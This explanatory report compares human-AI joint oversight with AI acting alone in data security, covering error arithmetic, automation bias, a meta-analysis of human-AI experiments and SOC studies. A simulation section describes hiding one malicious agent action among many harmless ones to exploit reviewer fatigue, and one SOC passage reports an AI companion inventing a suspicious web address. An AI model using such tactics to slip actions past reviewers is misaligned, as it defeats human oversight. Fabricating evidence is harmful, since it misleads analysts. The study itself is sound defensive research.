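# Human and AI oversight of data security, compared with AI acting alone

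## Who decides, and how the result is measured

Data security means keeping information away from people who have no right to it. Hospitals, banks and software companies handle far more emails, file transfers and logins than their staff could review, so software does most of the monitoring. Automated intrusion detection dates from about 1980, and in 1988 researchers were already proposing systems that would respond to an attack unsupervised, as Axelsson recounts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999).

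Current data security tools range from classifiers, which give an email or a file a risk score, to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as run commands, read files or send messages. Many organisations keep a person involved in these systems' decisions, and some laws require it. Involving a person may or may not keep data safer than letting the AI act alone. Testing this requires carefully defining who decides what and how to count errors.

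### Five ways to share one decision

A hospital employee attaches a spreadsheet to an email addressed to someone outside. The sheet may contain patients' names. The hospital can divide the decision to block the message in several ways:

- The AI blocks or releases the file, and its decision takes effect without a person reviewing it first. This is AI acting alone.
- The AI gives a recommendation and a person decides.
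- The AI handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Handing a decision over like this is escalation.
- The AI and a person each examine the file, and either can block it.
- The AI and a person each examine the file, and it goes out unless both want it blocked.

Joint oversight means that both a person and an AI system can affect the decision, so it covers everything on the list except AI acting alone. Human-in-the-loop is narrower because it requires a person to decide before the action takes effect. Under escalation, a person does this only for the files the AI passes on. Elsewhere, people use the phrase more loosely, partly because it comes from several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning,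 where the person's responses become training data.

### Misses, false alarms and the right comparison

A filter on outgoing files can let a leak through or block something harmless. The miss rate is the share of real leaks that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it blocks. Recall is the share of real leaks that it blocks, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of blocked files that really were leaks. Accuracy is a poor guide when leaks are rare. If ten files in 100,000 are leaks, a filter that never blocks anything is right 99.99% of the time.

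All of these measures assume that somebody knows which files were leaks, but that is often a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model label them in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a miss rate always depends on whose labels are used.

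The measured benefit of human oversight also depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and AI together do better than the person alone, from synergy, in which they do better than either alone. In one experiment it discusses, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A company that only tested its staff with and without the tool would have recorded a 14-point gain, but would not have learned that the AI alone was four points more accurate than the staff using it.

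Augmentation means that people working with AI do better than people alone, so it cannot show that joint oversight protects data better than AI acting alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation by agreeing with everything it recommends. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that it is then unclear why the person is there, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Those reasons can be good, and where they rule out full automation, augmentation is a sensible measure. In past experiments, the average combination of people and AI achieved augmentation but not synergy.

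### Combining two judgements

If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, simple probability gives the result for the two arrangements in which both examine every file. Independence means that the person is just as likely to miss a leak the AI missed as one it caught.

Say the AI catches a share *a* of real leaks and the person a share *h*. If either can block, a leak escapes only when both miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). The pair therefore catches 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). If both must agree, the pair catches only what both catch, *ah*. False alarms combine the same way, with the two false-alarm rates in place of *a* and *h*. Here is an invented example:

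| Arrangement | Leaks caught | Harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 2% |
| Person alone | 60% | 5% |
| Either can block | 96% | 6.9% |
| Both must agree | 54% | 0.1% |

Neither joint arrangement beats the AI on both measures, whatever the numbers. Unless a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, letting either party block a file raises both catches and false alarms, and requiring agreement lowers both. To catch more leaks with fewer false alarms, the arrangement has to use the person selectively, on files where the AI is likely to be wrong. Escalation and advice both attempt this, but their results cannot be calculated with such a short formula, because they depend on whether the AI's doubts, or the person's, fall on the files the AI gets wrong.

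### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption. If the employee has put the patient list in an encrypted archive, neither the AI nor the person can read it, so a second look adds nothing.

The correction to the formulas is the covariance of the two parties' errors, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses to describe how far human and AI mistakes overlap. It is positive when they err on the same items more often than they would by chance. The probability that both miss a leak is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) plus the covariance. In the invented example, that probability is 4% under independence. If the person misses every leak that the AI misses, it rises to 10%. Letting either party block then catches 90% of leaks, the same as the AI alone, but still adds the person's extra false alarms. If the two never miss the same leak, the pair catches everything. Both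 outcomes are possible with the same two catch rates, so measuring each party separately cannot show how well they will do together.

Attackers make this worse because they can look for errors that the human and the AI share. Littlewood and Strigini report in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that specialists often argue that duplicating a defence is useless against a systematic attack unless the duplicates differ. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines rules for combining two judgements that must accept any answer on which both agree. Under any such rule, however sophisticated, a file that both the human and the AI wrongly pass still goes out.

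Showing the AI's verdict to the person can create the overlap. Take 100 files, again invented, of which the AI judges 90 correctly. Working unaided, a person gets 72 of those 90 right and 6 of the other 10, for a total of 78. With the AI's verdict on the screen, the same person gets 76 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. The total is still 78, but the person now corrects two of the AI's errors instead of six. Overall accuracy alone would not show this change. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore recommends reporting results for the two groups separately.

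People also tend to read too much into an AI's agreement with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error as correlation neglect. The decision-maker treats the AI's signal as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what they already knew, and so counts the same evidence twice.

### When real threats are rare

Most security decisions concern harmless events. Suppose 10 of 100,000 files are leaks and the AI catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It finds 9 leaks and raises about 2,000 false alarms. Precision is under half a percent, so someone working through the alerts would read more than 200 for each leak they found.

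When attacks are a tiny fraction of events, the share of a detector's alarms that are real depends much more on its false-alarm rate than on its catch rate. Axelsson argued this about intrusion detection in 1999, using an assumed small computer installation that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

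The rarity of leaks also affects which joint arrangement looks better. If both must agree to block a file, the person reads only the 2,009 or so files the AI flagged, and at the rates in the table, about 5 leaks and 100 false alarms remain flagged. If either can block a file, the person must also read the 98,000 files the AI passed, which hospitals are unlikely to pay for.

The best arrangement depends on how many false alarms one missed leak is worth, so two organisations with identical tools and staff could reasonably choose opposite arrangements. Turan's scoring gives 50 penalty points for allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 for a false alarm. With the invented figures, the total penalty is about 2,050 for AI alone, 6,900 if either party can block and 330 if both must agree. Switching the filter off scores 500, so AI alone is worse than no filter under this weighting.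 But a leaked patient database could easily do more harm than fifty interrupted emails. If a miss counts for more than about 530 false alarms, AI alone scores better than requiring agreement. Above roughly 8,200, letting either party block scores best, leaving aside the time spent on the extra reading.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The arithmetic so far uses a fixed catch rate for the person, but research on automation gives reasons to doubt that the rate stays fixed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more, its operator's skill and awareness fade, which leaves the operator less ready when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

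Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, distinguishes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. In one of its experiments, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid, which stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the other instruments were always accurate.

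Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. This is augmentation, even though the students showed automation bias. Skitka did not test the aid acting alone, but by design it was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students improved on it by less than one event.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of its coding agent, the AI company Anthropic attributes it to repeatedly clicking "approve". Axelsson similarly expected that security staff would learn to ignore all alarms after a run of false ones. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), while Microsoft has argued for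 escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

Turan simulated a human reviewer who tires while checking actions escalated by an AI. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the AI escalated everything, and 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that escalated most routine actions, but never against one that escalated about a quarter. No human reviewer took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation is a reason to measure fatigue in real reviewers, but its percentages are not a sound basis for staffing decisions.

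### How security experts divide the work

Practitioners rarely reason in catch rates. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly chief information security officers in Switzerland, between November 2023 and January 2024. The interviewers used a five-level scale of automation, and the experts placed their own tasks on it:

| Level | What the AI does | Examples |
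|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends, and a person chooses | Risk assessment, policy drafting |
| Human approval | Proposes an action and waits | Patching, isolating infected machines |
| Human veto | Acts unless a person objects | Storage management |
| Execute and inform | Acts, then reports | Firewall configuration, detecting phishing emails |
| Fully automated | Acts without reporting | Malware detection, managing user privileges |

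For the hospital's spreadsheet, a person can overrule a block under either approval or veto. If nobody answers, the file goes out under approval but stays blocked under veto. The experts had trouble finding uses for the veto level, which is unfortunate because tired reviewers can be expected to leave requests unanswered.

Their choices depended on how much they trusted the AI, how urgent the task was, how much damage a mistake could do and whether they could undo it. Several would rather have the AI react too quickly and reverse the action later than hesitate during a damaging attack. By that reasoning, an AI could block the spreadsheet by itself because someone can release it later, but sending it calls for more caution because nobody can take it back.

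These are preferences, and for most of the experts' daily tasks the use of AI was still hypothetical. Roch and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen divisions of work caught more attacks. At least one division looks doubtful. The experts put isolating infected machines under human approval, treating it as a task that could wait, yet one of them observed that ransomware sometimes takes less than an hour to get from first infection to outbreak.

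## A meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI

Most experiments on people making decisions with AI concern subjects other than security, such as medical diagnosis, image labelling and demand forecasting. They are still relevant to dividing security decisions between people and AI because they measure how well the two do together compared with either alone, which the Swiss experts could only estimate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 such experiments.

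The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023, found by searching three research databases. An experiment qualified only if it reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measurements, which gave 370 separate comparisons. Requiring all three results excludes the many studies of AI assistance that never test the AI alone, as well as tasks that a person or an AI cannot do without the other.

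### What the average combination achieved

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. Suppose participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A *g* of −0.23 means the human-AI combination was 2.3 points less accurate than what it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

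On average, people and AI working together scored −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), and 0.64 compared with people alone (0.53 to 0.74). On the measures the researchers chose, an organisation would therefore have done better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

Choosing between joint oversight and AI acting alone calls for a third comparison, which Vaccaro and colleagues report in their supplement. Against AI alone, the average combination scored 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. That average also mixes very different experiments:

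| Comparisons included | Combination against the better party | Combination against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI better alone (249) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Person better alone (121) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks (336) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks (34) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |
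| Decisions with two options (132) | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) |

The effect of combining a person with an AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Where the person was better, the combination outperformed both. The very large gain over AI alone in those experiments overstates the benefit of combining them, because the person alone already outperformed the AI.

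The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, and the average combination did worse than the better party. In creation tasks, such as writing a summary, it did slightly better, but there were only 34 comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. Most of the security decisions considered here are decision tasks. Blocking or releasing a file, for example, is a choice between two options, and on such choices combinations did worse than the better party and about as well as AI alone.

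The overall result does not depend on any single experiment or paper, since leaving out any one keeps the synergy figure between −0.28 and −0.19. But the average is a poor forecast for any particular arrangement, because about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling chance. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

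### Birds and fake hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and pool of participants. On the fake-review task described earlier, the AI alone (73%) did better than people alone (55%) and the two together (69%). On identifying birds from photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

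For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people online and split them among three tasks and three conditions, with about 25 people in each combination. Every participant judged 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 22 of which were right, although the experimenters told participants that it was 90% accurate. One group worked without the AI, and another saw its answers. The third group saw its answers and also a warning on ten items of kinds that the AI usually got wrong, for instance that it was only 20% accurate on items like this.

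When identifying birds, only the people who saw the warnings did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The AI misidentified four out of five birds from two similar-looking woodpecker species. People who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI, because they trusted the AI even though they could tell the birds apart themselves.

For hotel reviews, the warnings covered very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. The warnings did not make people more accurate on those reviews, since people could not do better than the AI on them. Overall accuracy still rose, because people with the warnings followed the AI more often on the other 20 reviews, where it was nearly always right.

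Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the results of the two tasks differ because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Malone repeats this hypothesis in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It fits the bird and review tasks, but it fits a third task in the same experiments, classifying satellite images, less well. People alone were right about 90% of the time on that task, far more often than the AI, but neither the AI's answers nor the warnings significantly changed their overall accuracy. They had less room to improve, but the result suggests that being more accurate than the AI is not enough to guarantee a gain from working with it.

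### Someone has to know whom to trust

In more than 95% of the combinations in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A short formula shows what that person has to do. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person puts right, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. The accuracy of the two together is

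*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ao*.

The person improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must correct its errors at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they overturn its correct answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99, so a reviewer who overturns 1% of its correct decisions would have to catch 99% of its errors to do as well as the AI alone.

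A weaker judge with the final say does harm by changing more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. For every 100 hotel reviews, the participants' changes caused a net loss of about four correct answers. This happened even though the experimenters had overstated the AI's accuracy, which should have encouraged participants to follow it.

Choosing well who handles each case can make a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone, even when the person is the weaker of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI classified images and estimated how likely a person was to classify each one correctly. The AI kept the images it estimated it was more likely to get right and passed the rest to a person. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75% and the two together 84%. This reference uses the term escalation for passing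 cases on in this way, and here it achieved synergy without asking anyone to overrule the AI.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether synergy was positive or negative. In one of the three, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote by themselves.

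More recent tests of selection have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with human ratings when checking facts in AI outputs. The combination was more accurate than either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar method that picked the human's or the AI's answer to each item according to how confident each was. Across a wider range of tasks, it was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect selector could have gained at most 8.9 points.

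Both limits apply to security. A team can measure how often its analysts are right when the AI is wrong. If that share is tiny, no rule for handing cases to analysts will help much. If it is large, the team still has to find those cases without knowing the right answer.

### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

Across the 370 comparisons, it made no detectable difference whether the AI showed its reasoning or said how sure it was, though either might be expected to help people know when it is wrong. The average synergy score was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them, a gap that was also within the range of chance. Augmentation also barely changed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention and study the division of labour instead.

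That advice may go too far. The figures compare different experiments, so they cannot show that explanations are useless in a given task. Cabrera and colleagues' warnings, which gave information about the AI's reliability, helped in the bird task.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten of the studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When people saw explanations without this feedback, the average synergy score was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). On this account, explanations help once people have learned from outcomes which ones to believe.

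The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues make the same point and call for experiments to settle it.

They also report a broader criticism by the researcher Jessica Hullman and colleagues that many experiments on AI advice, including some in the meta-analysis, give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the right answer. A poor result may then reflect the experiment's design more than human weakness.

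Feedback is harder to arrange in security than in a laboratory. An analyst who blocks a harmless file will probably hear a complaint within the hour, but may never find out about releasing a stolen customer list. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Reviewers who hear only about their false alarms could also learn to let more through.

In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence produced more appropriate trust. For a suspicious email, that would mean showing the reviewer the sender's history and the link's real destination, but not the AI's verdict.

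### Newer studies of generative AI

The meta-analysis is old by the standards of AI, since its search ended in June 2023. Of its 370 comparisons, 65 used a mock AI like the one in the bird experiment, and many others used simple statistical models. Combinations of people and AI did worse with those statistical models than with deep learning, the technique behind current systems.

Average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, also notes that the 2022–23 studies by themselves show no overall effect. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have hoped that later experiments would show synergy.

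So far that hope has not come true. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This suggests that the apparent upward trend was a quirk of the sample, but it does not show that better AI has made combinations worse, because the synergy range overlaps with the earlier one.

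This time, experiments could qualify without testing the AI alone, and most of them did not test it. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, drawn from 54 experiments, include the AI-alone result needed to measure synergy. The rest of this newer evidence, more than nine tenths of it, cannot be used to tell whether the person improved on the AI.

Unlike the first analysis, this one found that combinations with some division of labour did significantly better on both augmentation and synergy, and that explanations were associated with greater augmentation. The division-of-labour result supports the earlier hunch about giving each party its own part of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

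AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked. The human authors also checked 30 papers at each step. The close match with the hand-built 2024 analysis is more reassuring than these audits, because the samples were small and two AI systems can make the same mistakes.

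### The referees' objections

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* contains the four referees' comments on the 2024 paper and the authors' replies. The first draft covered 25 papers from a single year, which one referee thought too narrow. The authors then extended it to 74 papers.

Augmentation was originally called "weak synergy". Another referee objected that when a strong AI improves a weaker person's performance, the AI gains nothing, and that Google or PowerPoint could help a person in the same way. The authors then adopted the present term. A further referee complained that pooling all the results hid important information, so the authors added separate figures for cases where the person alone did better than the AI alone and cases where the AI did better. These turned out to be more informative than the pooled result.

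In the objection most relevant to security, the referee argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about unusual cases and severe failures, which average performance does not capture. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. A person who makes an AI slightly worse on average could still be worth having if they prevent a severe failure.

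The authors agreed, replying that augmentation was a suitable measure for such settings, and added a passage recommending scores that weight errors by severity. Only the added passage answers the objection, because augmentation still averages over all cases and doesn't show which errors remain. The authors did not re-analyse the 106 experiments by severity of error, and many of the experiments reported only overall accuracy.

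### How far this carries to security

The hotel-review task resembles security work more than most tasks in the set do, because people wrote the fake reviews to deceive. It still differs from security work in three ways.

Half of the reviews in the collection were fake, whereas real leaks are rare. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the meta-analysis asked each participant to judge only 30 items. That is too few to show whether a reviewer would keep paying attention when only one file in 10,000 contains a leak.

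The score also counted a missed fake and a false accusation equally, which few hospitals would do with leaks and blocked emails.

Finally, the people who wrote the fake reviews did so before the experiment, so unlike attackers, they could not adjust to the AI or its users. The closest evidence on new kinds of attack is a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias*. It tested people and AI on unfamiliar kinds of cases in three tasks, and the combination did not outperform the AI alone. This is discouraging because one might expect human judgement to be most useful against attacks the AI has never seen.

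The experiments also tested few of the arrangements that security teams use. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 comparisons and found that every one came from a laboratory or online setting in which participants had a single task. Only two comparisons had the AI act unless a person vetoed it, and only four let the AI choose when to offer advice. One of the included studies simulated X-ray baggage screening, which involves searching for threats but is quite different from protecting data.

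In the MIT Sloan article, Vaccaro advises companies to run their own randomised comparison of people, AI and the two together, because many overestimate how well their current arrangement works. A security team could start with old alerts whose outcomes it knows. This would put no live data at risk, but it would reveal little about how attackers adapt or how fatigue affects reviewers.

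## Sorting phishing emails, intrusions and security alerts

Since the literature search for the first meta-analysis ended in 2023, researchers have tested AI on the daily work of security teams. Much of that work falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. Most of the tests compare people with and without AI, but a few also test the AI alone.

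### What an analyst does with an alert

Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, such as a burst of failed requests to a web server. A junior analyst then closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine at a large university's security operations centre (SOC). The analyst checks whether reputation services list the outside address as malicious, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and looks up who owns that machine. Each answer supplies the search term for the next system, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging whether alerts are real.

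Most alerts are false because real attacks are rare and security teams write broad rules to avoid missing them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. Often the rule has worked as intended, but the suspicious pattern is normal in that organisation. Passing on a harmless alert takes up some of a colleague's time, but if the analyst closes a real one, nobody may look at it again.

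### CSIRO's experiment with volunteers

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran an experiment that scored people, AI and the two together on security tasks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people six emails each. Three were phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Participants judged three emails alone and three while chatting with an assistant built on Llama2-7B, a small language model. Whether they started alone or with the assistant was set at random.

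For the intrusion task, 24people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, judged four samples of network traffic, two of which were attacks. They judged the first two samples on their own and the other two with GPT-4. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

The table includes F1, a score that combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). F1 is high only when both are high.

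| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | AI alone | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Phishing | People alone | 73% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Phishing | People with AI | 77% | 94% | 0.84 |
| Intrusion | AI alone | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Intrusion | People alone | 73% | 59% | 0.65 |
| Intrusion | People with AI | 78% | 75% | 0.77 |

People with AI had higher F1 scores on both tasks than either alone, which would be synergy, but the AI-alone scores rest on only six emails and four traffic samples. Llama2-7B flagged all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones. If it had flagged one fewer legitimate email, its F1 would have been 0.86, above the score for people with AI. On the intrusion task, GPT-4 found one of the two attacks, and finding the other would have given it a perfect score. Everyone on that task worked alone first, so practice may explain some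 of the improvement.

The experiment is more informative about how people responded to advice. The phishing assistant's replies were right 79% of the time, inconclusive 12% and wrong 9%. About half the replies gave a definite verdict, and participants were more likely to follow these, even when the verdict was wrong. Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times and gave up a right answer after bad advice 8 times. They also ignored correct advice 14 times, often because it sounded tentative. A confident tone therefore helps only if the model is more often right when it sounds sure.

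Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found similarly mixed results in two focus groups of master's students, 11 working unaided and 10 allowed to use any language model. 88% of the students with a model recognised that one harmless message was not phishing, compared with 18% of those without. On a harder question about matching defences to threats, students with a model often chose spare systems to defend against stealthy, long-term intrusions, against which they offer little protection. Pekaric and colleagues attribute such plausible but unsuitable answers to over-reliance. They recommend adding a group in which a model answers alone, which would help show whether the students had copied the model's mistakes or made their own.

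### How working analysts use AI

Professional analysts seem less inclined to ask for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to interpret technical data, edit text and analyse malicious code. Only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious (CSIRO, 2025), whereas 49% of questions in the phishing experiment asked the assistant to classify the email. The queries show that analysts kept the decision for themselves, but not whether their decisions became more accurate.

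The university SOC went further and let an AI agent investigate alerts. Two PhD students from the research team took jobs there as analysts, learned the routine and built the agent, a "companion" that does the lookups and drafts the report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst still decides how to close each alert. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves between April and July 2026.

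The analysts reused at least part of the companion's draft on 91% of the alerts but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 alerts they deleted the action it recommended, and they never added a stronger one. The companion rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which gives outsiders a route to a machine inside the network. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the companion could not find this out with its tools. A person can contribute local knowledge like this even when the AI has investigated well, at least until someone writes it into the AI's instructions.

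Nobody independently checked the 108 verdicts, so when analysts downgraded alerts, they may have removed false alarms, dismissed real attacks, or both. The companion labelled seven alerts malicious that analysts labelled harmless. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the companion and the other six judgement calls. On another alert, the companion made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

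The analysts hardly used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up. They ran three alerts through it in the first four weeks and the other 105 in the following two months. The language model could not produce the screenshots itself, whereas it could have invented a written account of a search result. The change fits Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that people trust an AI more appropriately when they see evidence without the AI's verdict, although these analysts saw both.

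Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time. Their median times per alert were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The comparison is weak because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work used to take. The slowest analyst estimated that routine alerts used to take 8 minutes and complex ones 20 to 30, so that analyst may have saved nothing on routine alerts.

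### Microsoft's trials

Microsoft has run several studies of its security assistant, Security Copilot. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) compared organisations that had adopted the assistant with others that had not, without random assignment. Adopters resolved incidents 30% faster in the third month, with no clear gain in the first two. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using a commercial tool, Dropzone AI, were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. These studies compare people with and without AI, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

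The AI can be scored alone in a later Microsoft trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only those it flags, so an email counts as phishing only if both the agent and an analyst judge it to be phishing.

Bono had 167 professional analysts sort 25 emails each. Fifty-two analysts worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but did not know that an AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono added errors by changing some of its verdicts and explanations. Each analyst's queue contained five phishing emails, one of which the agent appeared to have missed, and 20 harmless emails,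 one of which it appeared to have flagged. These errors gave the agent 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft had measured internally.

Analysts without the agent had an average F1 of 0.53. On the emails the agent had flagged, analysts who saw its verdicts scored 0.93 without the planted errors and 0.77 with them, which Bono reports as gains of 77% and 48%. The study had no AI-alone group, but the agent's score can be calculated from its verdicts and is 1.00 without the planted errors and 0.80 with them. Seeing the verdicts greatly improved the analysts' scores, but their review slightly lowered the score the agent would have had alone.

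Bono also reports how often analysts agreed with each kind of verdict. From those percentages one can work out what several arrangements would have achieved on the queue with planted errors:

| Arrangement | Phishing caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 5% |
| Analysts without the agent | About 80% | 36% |
| Analysts review only what the agent flags | 70% | 3% |
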